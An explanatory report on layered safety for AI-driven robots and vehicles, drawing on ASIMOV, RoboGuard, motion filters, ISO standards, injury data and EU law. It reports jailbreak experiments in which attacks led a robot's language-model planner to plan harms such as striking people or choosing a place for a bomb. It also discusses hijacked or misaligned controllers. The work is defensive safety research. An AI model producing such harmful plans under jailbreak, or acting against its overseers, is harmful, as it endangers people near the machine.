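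A further process looks for cases in which a rule gives the wrong answer. For example, Asimov's First Law, taken literally, would stop a robot surgeon from making an incision, so the software changes the law to one about minimising harm. It can repeat this until it finds no more counterexamples.

To apply the constitution, the system shows a model the rules, the scene and an instruction, and asks whether the instruction violates the rules. The team scored the answers against human judgements in a collection of tests called ASIMOV. They ran every constitution twice, first with a normal model and then with one told to reverse its own sense of good and bad while still obeying the constitution. The second run imitates a model whose values have gone wrong. These are some of the results with Gemini 1.5 Pro:

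| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people, normal model | Agreement with people, reversed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Good person" rules, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

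The team's headline figure of 84.3 per cent is the average of the last row. With a normal model, the long constitution gains only about four percentage points over having no constitution, and two short rules about what a good person would do gained slightly more. The long constitution helps more when the model's own values are reversed. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that a model can follow a specific rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" without judging what is good, so there is less for bad values to distort. The 33.6 per cent figure makes the contrast look larger than it is, because a model without a constitution had to answer a different question, whether the instruction was desirable.

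A model takes longer to answer when it must first read a 298,000-character document, and few owners would check one that long. More amendments do not always help. Five rounds of amendment raised one 32-rule constitution's average score from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent, but ten rounds lowered the Three Laws' average from 75.1 to 67.7 per cent.

Some failures come from applying a sensible rule without judgment. In a live demonstration, the model correctly objected to using a knife on a hand. It also objected to cutting a banana, which it classed as a fragile item, and an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues regard the egg as a moral question on which people disagree, and want humans to review and edit any constitution before use. They also propose running the constitution in a separate, protected "safety brain" that checks the main model's commands, though they had not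 built the complete system.

### Testing judgement against hospital records

Much of ASIMOV is based on real injuries. A US monitoring system collects injury reports from about 100 hospital emergency departments, with short descriptions of what happened, such as a man stepping on a nail. Jindal and colleagues used such records for a second version, ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 pictures with physical limits attached. Human raters supplied the correct answers, and the team dropped scenarios on which the raters disagreed too much.

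In September 2025 the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic identified the likely injury in a written scenario 92.3 per cent of the time on average. They did worse as the questions came closer to what a robot has to do. The top score was 74 per cent for judging whether a proposed action would reduce or increase the risk, and 66 per cent for judging how bad an injury could still be after the action. When the models had to recognise risks in video, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and by 40 for GPT-5. In tasks that used pictures, the models broke stated limits between 38.6 and 75 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury were off by 0.75 seconds on average, enough time to move about a metre at walking pace.

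Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best AI can do at the end of 2026, but the pattern may still hold. Smaller, faster models generally scored lower than large ones, and a robot that must react within a fraction of a second often has to use a small one. Giving the models more time to reason reduced their errors, but a robot reacting to a falling glass doesn't have that time.

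Google DeepMind has continued this work with ASIMOV-Agentic, described in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). ASIMOV-Agentic tests whether a robot's planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a human for help when unsure. Asking for help seems especially valuable, since a model that can detect when its judgement is unreliable can hand over the cases it would get wrong.

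### Checking the plan: RoboGuard

With a constitution, a language model interprets the rules and judges whether the robot is following them. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a guardrail developed mainly at the University of Pennsylvania. RoboGuard uses a language model only to write precise rules for the scene, and conventional software then checks the robot's plan against them.

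The designer first gives RoboGuard a description of what the robot can do and a few general rules. The three rules used in the experiments required the robot to respect privacy, not harm anyone and avoid potentially hazardous areas. As the robot works, it builds a map of objects, places and the connections between places. RoboGuard passes the map and the rules to a language model that never sees the user's instructions, so a user cannot manipulate it directly. The model reasons through each rule and turns it into a formula specific to the scene.

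The formulas are in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. Suppose that the map shows a corridor, a storeroom and a loading bay where a forklift is working. The rule about hazardous areas could become

G ¬goto(loading_bay),

where G means "always" and ¬ means "not". The robot must never go to the loading bay. The notation can also express order, for example that the robot may not leave the kitchen until the stove is off. RoboGuard joins the separate formulas into one, which is true only if all of them are:

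φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ.

The software converts this formula into an automaton, a diagram of permitted and forbidden conditions with arrows for the robot's actions, and checks the robot's plan against it. If the robot plans to visit the storeroom and then the loading bay, the first step is permitted but the second leads to a forbidden condition, so RoboGuard rejects the plan and substitutes behaviour that satisfies the formula. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting behaviour always complies with φ_safe, whatever the original plan was, but they do not prove that φ_safe describes safety well.

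The tests covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including hitting a person, blocking an emergency exit and looking for the place where a bomb would do the most harm. Each behaviour had ten wordings, and each of the 70 prompts ran in a small indoor, a large indoor and an outdoor setting, for 210 trials per type of attack. The robot's planner and RoboGuard both used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows how often the simulated robot ended up with a harmful plan.

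| Type of attempt | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Standard jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated jailbreak, prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated jailbreak that sees the guard's inputs and outputs | Not tested | 2.5% |
| Automated jailbreak that also sees the guard's internal state | Not tested | 5.2% |

The first row supports ordinary safety training, which was nearly enough when people simply asked for something harmful. The later rows show that a determined user could get past most of that protection, and that adding a separate check restored much of it. Out of 210 trials, 2.3 per cent is about five and 5.2 per cent is about eleven. RoboGuard let the robot complete all ten harmless tasks, but ten tasks are weak evidence that it will rarely interfere with harmless work.

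The team also tested RoboGuard on a real wheeled robot with 35 harmful prompts. RoboGuard cut the automated attack's success rate from 100% to 0%. In one trial, the robot was told to find a person and run into them. Its map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard let it explore. When a person appeared, RoboGuard generated a new rule and stopped the robot from approaching, which a fixed list of forbidden places could not have done.

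RoboGuard's weak point is the step in which a language model writes the safety formulas. Some tests required the model to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool, and it sometimes failed. When the model's step-by-step reasoning was removed, the share of attacks that succeeded in one set of environments rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rival system, traced every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard in the paper's tests to a faulty formula. In one case the formula forbade the robot to switch an oven off, when the danger was leaving it on, and the checking software enforced it.

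RoboGuard also depends on the robot's map. If the map omits a person, no formula will protect them.

### Filtering the movement

Even with a good plan, the robot must decide many times a second how fast to move and in which direction. A motion filter sits between the controller and the motors and corrects commands that would lead to an unsafe state. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function h whose value is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the boundary of safety and negative beyond it. The filter limits how quickly h may fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero.

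Take a robot that must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. If d is the distance between them in metres, then

h = d − 0.5,

and a simple rule is that h may not fall by more than h per second:

dh/dt ≥ −h.

For a robot heading straight for the person, this means its speed in metres per second may not exceed h. It may approach at 1.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, but must slow to 0.3 by the time it is 0.8 metres away. If it starts at 2 metres and always goes as fast as the rule allows, it will be about 1.05 metres away after one second and 0.57 metres away after three. It keeps getting closer to the half-metre line but never crosses it.

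The filter leaves permitted commands unchanged and replaces the others with the nearest permitted one. If the controller commands 1 metre per second at a distance of 0.8 metres, the motors receive 0.3. Like a wall, the filter works whether the unsafe command comes from a bug, a malicious order or a strange goal, provided that the controller cannot bypass it. Taheri and colleagues describe a system called VLSA that applies the method to robot foundation models. It represents the obstacle and the robot's hand as ellipsoids, which keeps the calculation simple, and alters the model's command only when a collision is imminent.

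All this assumes that the robot knows d. Suppose that its sensors overstate every distance by 0.4 metres:

| True distance | Distance the sensors report | Correct speed limit | Speed limit the filter applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 2.4 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.9 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 1.2 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.9 m | 0 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.5 m | Back away | 0 m/s |

A mathematical guarantee that a robot will keep a safe distance from people holds only for the world as the robot perceives it. If a robot programmed to stop half a metre from a person overestimates the distance by 0.4 metres, it will stop 0.1 metres away, though by its own calculation it has obeyed the rule. With an error of more than half a metre, it would hit the person while its records showed a safe distance throughout.

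Engineers can add a margin for sensor error. If a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people, and engineers know that its distance readings are never off by more than 0.4 metres, they can have it stop when the reading is 0.9 metres. When the sensors are accurate, however, the robot stops 0.9 metres away, which is inconvenient if it is meant to hand someone a cup. A margin also doesn't help if the camera fails to detect the person.

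The rule also assumes that the robot can brake hard enough and has room to move. To follow the rule from 2 metres away, the robot must be able to slow down by 1.5 metres per second every second. If the person walks towards it at 1 metre per second, the filter must make the robot back away at 0.7 metres per second when they are 0.8 metres apart, which it can't do with a wall behind it.

### Combining the layers

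A distance filter of this kind has no information about what the robot is carrying. Half a metre may be plenty for a robot holding a towel but far too little for one holding a pan of hot oil. *Modular Safety Guardrails* describes how a judgement about context could set the filter's limits. A robot might be carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child comes in and moves towards its path. A monitoring model would detect the danger and set a keep-out zone that moves with the child and is wider because the pan is hot. The motion filter would then enforce this zone like any other. If the monitor raised the minimum distance from 0.5 to 1.2 metres, for instance, a robot 2 metres away would have to slow from 1.5 to 0.8 metres per second.

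This is the best answer to the objection about the wrong layer, because it uses reliable mathematics to enforce a decision that could not have been reached mathematically. The decision is still as fallible as the model that makes it.

The Pennsylvania researchers, writing with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, call for layers of safeguards throughout the system: explicit rules in the model's instructions, safety checks at several stages and training data that includes information about safety. They note that in the past a robot could often just shut down when it reached a preset limit, because its designers had foreseen most of the risks. Barez, one of the co-authors, also proposed physical brakes because he distrusted the controller. The two proposals are consistent, since brakes can't make judgments such as whether a cup is too hot for a child.

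How much protection multiple safeguards add depends on whether they fail independently. If three checks each miss one dangerous action in ten and their misses are unrelated, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three rely on the same camera and it does not detect a child, the second and third checks add nothing. Training, constitutions, plan checkers and motion filters can easily share a source of error because they all rely on the robot's perception.

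Google DeepMind already combines several of these methods. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes models that reason about safety before acting and call on lower-level systems, such as collision avoidance, when needed. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, July 2026) reports that the company's newest planning model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The terms of use in the company's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tell customers not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport.

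## The case for limits built into the machine

Google DeepMind says its own AI is not a safety-rated system. Where that is true of a company's AI, something else has to provide the protection. One option is to limit what the machine's body can do. If a robot's motors are too weak to crush a hand, its AI doesn't have to judge how hard to grip, and nobody has to rebuild the room around it. The limit goes wherever the machine goes, as a safeguard in the AI does, but like a wall, it doesn't depend on the controller working correctly. Speed limiters in cars work on the same principle. Only attackers who build their own machines can avoid such limits entirely.

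### RAND's pyramid

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025), Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, make the policy case for building limits into the machine. They worry that a single software update could put millions of robots under the control of a criminal, a hostile state or an AI with its own goals. Their worst scenarios include a coordinated attack on a port.

The proposed defences form a pyramid. The base is safe design, so that a robot that breaks down still ends up in a harmless state. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top is law, including liability for manufacturers, compulsory standards and bans on the most dangerous combinations of features.

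The main idea is least functionality, a principle from cybersecurity that a system should have only the functions its job requires, because an intruder can't misuse a function that isn't there. For a robot, this means no arms unless it has to handle things, motors only as fast and strong as the task demands, and a processor too small to run a large AI model if the job doesn't need one. The maker would have to justify each addition. A hijacker could do less harm with a robot vacuum cleaner, which can do little more than bump into furniture, than with a humanoid robot, which has hands.

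Vermeer and colleagues list several possible rules, not all of which are limits built into the machine. The table applies the hostile-controller test to six of the rules.

| Proposed rule | Would it work under a hostile controller? |
|---|---|
| Limit speed, range of motion and torque (turning force) | Yes, if the limit sits in hardware or circuits that the controller cannot change |
| Leave out arms, sensors and computing power that the job does not need | Yes |
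| Allow software updates only over a wire at an authorised charging station | It keeps some hijackers out, but does nothing about one who has got in |
| Fit a receiver for "keep away" signals | No, unless the receiver can override the controller |
| Fit a receiver for remote shutdown | Only if it acts on the motors directly |
| Ban artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at any intellectual task, from robot controllers | No, because it is a legal rule about which controller to install |

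Speed, reach and strength make a robot useful to both its owner and a hijacker, and Vermeer and colleagues find few if any restrictions that would have no economic cost. Bans are also hard to enforce. Malicious builders would ignore them, legitimate ones could follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, and inspectors might not keep up with the number of robots. Vermeer and colleagues therefore want most restrictions to depend on context. They would place few rules on a floor-cleaning robot in an office but keep it out of a military command centre.

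The case so far rests on arguments and scenarios rather than experiments. The evidence on how machine limits perform comes from factories, which have used them for decades.

### From fences to shared floors

The first factory robot, Unimate, began work in a General Motors die-casting plant in 1961. According to ANSI's article *ISO 10218-1:2025*, it could move parts weighing up to 500 pounds by following a stored sequence of steps. Factories kept people away from such robots by putting the robots in fenced cells, a pure form of environmental hardening.

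But somebody has to load the parts and clear the jams, so engineers added gates with switches that stop the robot when a gate opens. They also added light curtains, which are rows of light beams across an opening. If a person breaks a beam, a safety circuit stops the robot. A light curtain cannot hold back a moving arm and protects people only if that circuit works, so it belongs with the limits built into the machine, even though it looks like part of the fence.

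Over the past two decades, manufacturers have also sold lighter arms with rounded edges, known as cobots, for work beside people without a fence. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) cites studies in which people and robots working together cut the time per task by up to half compared with people alone. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published contact limits for such work in ISO/TS 15066. In February 2025 it moved them, unchanged, into the revised standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218.

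The revision drops the term "collaborative robot". ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) explains that only an application can be collaborative, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece and task, so an arm that is safe on its own may not be safe when it holds a knife. The new edition also requires over 20 protective functions in the robot itself, where the 2011 edition had only a few, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

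### Keeping a distance and stopping in time

One way to share a floor is for the robot to slow down and stop as people approach. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. In simplified form, the distance at which the robot must start to stop is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z.

Here v_h is the speed of the person, usually taken as 1.6 metres per second, and v_r is the speed of the robot. T_r is the time the system takes to react, and T_s is the time the robot takes to stop. B is the distance the robot covers while braking. C allows for a hand that reaches in before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

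Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre per second reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3, covering 0.15 metres as it brakes. If the allowances C and Z total 0.25 metres, the required separation S is 1.14 metres. More than half of that is the distance the person walks while the robot reacts and stops. If the robot moves at only 0.25 metres per second and can stop in 0.1 seconds, S falls to about 0.61 metres. A motion filter in the AI's software does a similar calculation, but here safety-rated sensors and circuits do it, and the AI cannot change the result.

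The robot can stop in several ways. An immediate stop cuts the power to the motors, and mechanical brakes lock the joints. A controlled stop uses the motors to slow the arm smoothly, then cuts the power. In a monitored standstill, the motors keep their power, and a safety circuit cuts it if the arm moves.

ISO 10218 also sets out how reliable each protective function should be. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee, gives these defaults, from which a designer may depart after a fuller risk assessment:

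| Function | Result | Default reliability level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous functions cease | c |
| Protective stop, triggered by a device such as a light curtain | The hazardous functions it guards against cease | d |
| Reduced speed | No faster than 250 millimetres per second | d |

Level d means fewer than one dangerous failure of the function per million hours, or less than one in 114 years of continuous operation. Nobody can give such an hourly figure for a language model's judgement, which is a good reason to keep that judgement out of these circuits. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) takes the same position. The level d figure covers only failures of the function, though, and not a light curtain in the wrong place or a worker who has climbed in behind it.

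### How hard a robot may push

When contact is likely or intended, keeping the robot at a distance can't protect people, so its touch must be harmless. This approach is called power and force limiting. The limits come largely from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a measuring device against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a maximum force of 140 newtons for the chest, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and 130 newtons for the forehead.

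These limits apply when the robot traps a body part. If the body part can recoil and the contact lasts less than half a second, ISO/TS 15066 generally allows at least twice as much, because tissue tolerates brief loads better. This higher allowance does not apply to the head. Separate pressure limits cover edges and corners, which concentrate a modest force on a small area.

A robot can't know in advance what force a collision will produce, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. Zanella and colleagues set out the steps. Suppose that a robot part with effective mass m_R strikes a body part with effective mass m_H at speed v. Some of the energy goes into pushing the body part along, and the rest compresses the tissue. The compressing share is

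½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).

The calculation treats tissue as a spring of stiffness k, which stores F²/2k when the force reaches F. Setting the two equal gives the highest permissible speed:

v_max = F_max / √(μk).

For a short blow to the chest, F_max is 280 newtons, k is 25 newtons per millimetre and m_H is 40 kilograms. The speed limit then depends on how heavy the robot is:

| Effective mass of the moving part and its load | Highest speed |
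|---|---|
| 5 kg | 0.84 m/s |
| 20 kg | 0.48 m/s |
| 60 kg | 0.36 m/s |

The forehead is six times as stiff as the chest, and its force limit is not raised for short blows. The 5-kilogram arm would have to slow to about 0.22 metres per second wherever it might hit someone's forehead.

Researchers have found several weak points in this scheme. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports that volunteers began to feel pain below the ISO limits but reached the most they could bear above them. Very few of those who reached that maximum had even minor bruises. So a robot that obeys the limits may hurt people, but its blunt surfaces probably won't injure a healthy adult. A 2022 critique, also titled *ISO/TS 15066*, found that the specification defines a trapping contact in two ways. If a robot pinches a hand and retracts at once, one definition permits twice the force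 of the other.

The tool a robot holds affects the risk of injury as much as the arm does. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes German tests in which a lightweight robot drove sharp tools, such as knives and screwdrivers, into soft material, including lamb. With collision detection switched off, the tools penetrated deeply. ISO/TS 15066 bans sharp shapes on the robot's own surface, as *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* notes, but some jobs require the robot to use a blade.

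It also matters where the limit is stored. An installer normally enters the maximum speed and force as settings, so these limits are only as secure as the access controls on the settings, and ISO has added cybersecurity requirements to the 2025 edition. A robot built to be weak avoids this problem. The new edition creates a class for such robots, and Jacek Taczała of the robot maker Mitsubishi Electric gives its limits as 10 kilograms, 50 newtons and 250 millimetres per second. At that mass and speed, a robot carries about 0.3 joules, roughly an eightieth of the energy of the small drone in the first section. IBF Solutions notes that these robots face lighter reliability requirements because a failed circuit could release so little energy.

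### What the injury records contain

Injury records offer a way to test the claim that engineers have already solved collision safety.

| Source | Period and place | Cases | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | At least 24 during maintenance; 34 involved stationary robots |
| Lee and colleagues | South Korea, 2009–2019 | 369 injury accidents | 46% in operation, 43% in maintenance, 11% in installation or preparation |
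| *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* | US, 2015–2022 | 77 severe accidents | 54 with stationary robots, 23 with mobile ones |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | 1,076 compensation claims | 150 with caged robots, 336 with uncaged, 590 unknown |

In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) identified 41 deaths by searching a national census of fatal injuries for words such as "robot". In 32 of them, the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. Where the description named the maintenance task, it was usually unjamming the machine, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. Ten descriptions mentioned a cell, cage or light curtain, but more of the sites may have had one, because many descriptions were too brief to include it. Nobody has published a count of deaths that occurred both inside a fence and during maintenance or setup.

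*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes the death of a die-cast operator who had 15 years' experience and was reputedly among the best in the plant with its robots. In July 1984 he entered a robot's cell without switching the robot off, and the back of the robot pinned him against a fixed "safety pole". A fence keeps people out of a robot's reach, but if someone is already inside, a fixed object can cause them to be crushed when they would otherwise only have been shoved.

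The pattern seems to be the same in Korea. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) found that 52 per cent of the accidents trapped or crushed somebody and 36 per cent were collisions. Even most of the accidents "in operation" involved abnormal work, such as removing a foreign object without stopping the robot properly. In the severe American accidents covered by *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet.

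The Ohio claims are milder. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) report in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* that 85 per cent led to no more than a week off work. Nearly a third were strains or falls, which a cap on the robot's force would not have prevented. The number of claims fell by 51 per cent over the period, and the researchers suggest that better standards may have helped. That is plausible, but the fall in risk cannot be measured without knowing how many hours people spent near robots. The lack of such figures also weakens the comparison between caged and uncaged robots.

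It also weakens reassurance. *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* (Anandan, 2015), an article for an industry association, calls robot deaths rare. It counts 27 in federal reports from 1984 to 2013, against 4,585 workplace deaths of all kinds in 2013 alone. The total is small, but few of the workers who died in 2013 had ever stood within reach of a robot, so the comparison is a poor measure of the danger to people who work near one.

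The problem is therefore only partly solved. Engineers know how to stop an arm before it reaches a person, and how to make a weak arm touch someone harmlessly, but the records mostly describe strong robots with the power on and a worker within reach, often because something had jammed. Layne recommends respecting the guarded area, and shutting off all power and locking the switch before going in. This is sound advice, but it depends on a tired technician following a procedure while the production line stands idle, and NIOSH ranks procedures near the bottom of its hierarchy of controls for that reason. A force limit would still protect a person inside the cell, but a robot that handles heavy castings can't do its job under such a limit. The records are also mostly about conventional programs repeating fixed motions, so they are little help in assessing robots that choose their own movements.

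### Robots that fall when they stop

Every protection in the factory scheme works by bringing the machine to a stop. A bolted-down arm can stay still without power because its brakes hold it in place. A humanoid stays upright by constantly making small corrections, so it collapses when its motors lose power.

Such a fall releases far more energy than the contact limits allow. If a 70-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules, whereas the 5-kilogram arm at its permitted speed carries less than 2. Capping the motors does not reduce the energy of the fall, because gravity supplies it. The robot might fall on the person whose approach triggered the stop.

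Keeping the power on creates a different problem, because a humanoid can stand still only while its balancing software works. Its safe state therefore depends on the controller. A simple circuit can stop a faulty or hijacked AI from moving a robot arm by cutting the current, but cutting the current to a standing humanoid makes it fall over.

One solution is to lower the robot to the ground before cutting the power. In September 2026 Agility Robotics, an American company whose robots are used by Amazon and Toyota, unveiled a humanoid called Digit 5. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. The headline's mention of fear is a joke. Agility says that the robot responds to people by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", so kneeling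 is one response among several.

Kneeling is sensible because a robot near the floor has little distance left to fall. But the robot must first detect the person, which Digit 5 does with cameras and other sensors, Agility's own AI algorithms and an Nvidia chip. It must then finish kneeling before the person reaches it. If kneeling took two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres, which is further than the view round many warehouse corners. The behaviour counts as a machine limit only if the monitoring system can force the robot down when the main controller is commanding something else. Otherwise it is an agent-level safeguard that a hijacker could switch off. A promotional video cannot show how often the robot fails to kneel.

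Standards lag behind the technology, as Sárosi (2025) found in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, a review of 121 studies. Most researchers worked on physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards or cybersecurity. ISO 10218 covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and where the people present are working adults. Its part on the robot itself, *Robotics* (2025), leaves out healthcare robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. A separate ISO project, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that must balance actively.

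Manufacturers are moving ahead of the rules. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expected humanoids to work outside fences within 18 months and judged the rules nowhere near ready. He also cited Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who argues that by the time a robot has to rely on avoiding a collision, an earlier decision has already gone wrong. This point favours safeguards in the AI.

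### What European law requires from January 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It does not apply to ordinary cars, which have their own approval rules. For the machines it does cover, several of its requirements amount to machine limits in legal form:

- Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazard, where the risks make this appropriate.
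- The manufacturer must fix the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times.
- Autonomous mobile machines must, where relevant, let a human supervisor stop them remotely or send them to a safe position and safe state.
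- If a safety function itself relies on self-evolving machine learning, an independent body must assess it before sale.

The second and third requirements come close to this report's definition of a machine limit. The last requirement lets manufacturers use AI for safety but makes it harder to use than a conventional circuit. The phrase "self-evolving" may cause disputes, since a manufacturer could argue that a robot foundation model no longer evolves if it stops learning before it leaves the factory.

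The Regulation states goals and leaves the numbers to standards. IBF Solutions reports that on 7 September 2026 the EU listed the new ISO 10218 under the outgoing Directive, so manufacturers who follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Listing under the Regulation is a separate step. There is no finished balancing standard for humanoids, so each manufacturer will have to argue for itself that falling over, or kneeling down, is a safe state.

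### What the limits cost

Zanella and colleagues remark that a robot could trivially satisfy the safety standards by staying switched off. Every limit likewise gives up some usefulness for safety. An arm limited to 0.48 metres per second takes more than four times as long to cross a workbench as one moving at 2 metres per second, so a factory may reasonably prefer a fast robot behind a fence to a slow one in the open.

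Strength is harder to give up than speed. A robot that can never exert more than 140 newtons, the limit for a trapped chest, cannot lift more than about 14 kilograms, and one in the weakest ISO class can lift about 5. Digit 5 can lift 50 pounds, which takes about 220 newtons, so it is physically able to exceed the chest limit. Lifting a 70-kilogram patient takes nearly 700 newtons, five times that limit.

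Vermeer and colleagues suggest limiting the grip strength and range of motion of elder-care robots so that they don't pinch people while lifting them. Slow movement would also help, as would broad, padded supports that spread the load. But these measures can't remove the risk that comes from the force needed to lift. A robot strong enough to raise a patient can also press a frail person against a bed rail. A circuit could allow full force only during a lift, but something would have to determine whether a lift was under way and whether the patient was in the right position.

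The principle of least functionality suggests a different machine, such as a ceiling hoist, which already lifts patients in a sling and has no fingers, legs or way of leaving the room. But a hoist can't fetch a glass of water or help with a sleeve, and it needs a nurse to fasten the sling.

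## Barriers and road design against vehicles

Cars and lorries are the heaviest machines that most people pass every day, and a strong enough steel post will stop one whether a person or an AI is driving. But a post protects only the few metres behind it, and a large city has hundreds of places where people gather beside traffic. The value of barriers therefore depends on whether a city can protect enough of these places, soon enough and at a price it will pay.

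### What a crash rating covers

CPNI, the British security adviser now called the National Protective Security Authority, distinguishes two products that can look alike. A "vehicle barrier", like the plastic posts of the San Jose cycle lane, keeps out drivers who comply with it, but nobody should rely on it to stop a hostile one. A "vehicle security barrier" has passed a crash test at an independent laboratory.

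*Security and resilience* (ISO 22343-1, 2023) sets out the international impact test for vehicle barriers. Testers send a vehicle into the barrier once, with no human at the wheel, so every rating describes a driverless impact. They record the vehicle's type, mass and speed, the angle of impact, and the penetration, or how far the vehicle got past the barrier. The vehicles range from passenger cars and pickups to heavy goods lorries. The standard replaced a 2013 ISO agreement, IWA 14-1.

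The test method covers penetration distances of up to 25 metres, so a rated barrier can still let a lorry travel that far. For cars, ISO measures penetration from the front of the barrier to the base of the windscreen, so a car with zero penetration may still have its bonnet among the people behind the barrier. The 2023 edition added a requirement to report how far the foremost part of the vehicle travelled, which helps planners decide how far back a crowd should stand.

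A rating also doesn't cover explosions, tampering or attacks on the barrier's control system. Fixed posts have no control system to attack, but powered bollards that rise and sink on command do. If a town connects one to a network, the bollard itself needs protection.

### Speed and road layout

The energy that a barrier must absorb grows with the square of the vehicle's speed. These figures are for a 3,000-kilogram pickup, about the weight of a large electric one:

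| Speed | Kinetic energy | Compared with 16 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 16 km/h (10 mph) | 30 kJ | 1 |
| 32 km/h (20 mph) | 119 kJ | 4 |
| 48 km/h (30 mph) | 267 kJ | 9 |
| 80 km/h (50 mph) | 741 kJ | 25 |
| 112 km/h (70 mph) | 1,452 kJ | 49 |

Dividing the energy by the stopping distance gives the average force. To stop the pickup within one metre, a barrier must exert about 30 kilonewtons at 16 km/h, roughly the weight of three tonnes. At 80 km/h it must exert 741 kilonewtons, the weight of about 75 tonnes. Foundations that can resist such a force are deep and expensive, and old streets often have pipes and cables where the concrete would go.

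Planners can avoid some of this expense by making sure that nothing arrives at 80 km/h. A vehicle going round a bend of radius r cannot exceed about

v = √(μgr),

where μ is the grip of the tyres and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a grip of 0.7 and a radius of 6 metres, the limit is about 23 km/h, at which the pickup carries 62 kilojoules. A tight corner before the crowd thus removes more than nine-tenths of the energy of a straight approach at 80 km/h, and it does so for any controller, because the limit comes from friction. CPNI recommends traffic calming for this purpose, to keep approach speeds "to a manageable level".

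Road layout has its own drawbacks. New Orleans tried a winding course on St. Charles Avenue for the 2025 Mardi Gras parades. According to Axios' *Bourbon Street should be for pedestrians only, counterterrorism expert says* (2025), the city's security consultants found that the course did not protect parade-goers adequately and impeded emergency crews.

### Bourbon Street

The consultants were in New Orleans because of an attack early on New Year's Day 2025, when a man inspired by the Islamic State group drove an electric pickup into the crowd on Bourbon Street. He killed 14 people and injured 57 before police shot him dead. The only obstacle at the entrance he used was a parked police car. The city had owned steel barriers for seven years but was replacing them at the time.

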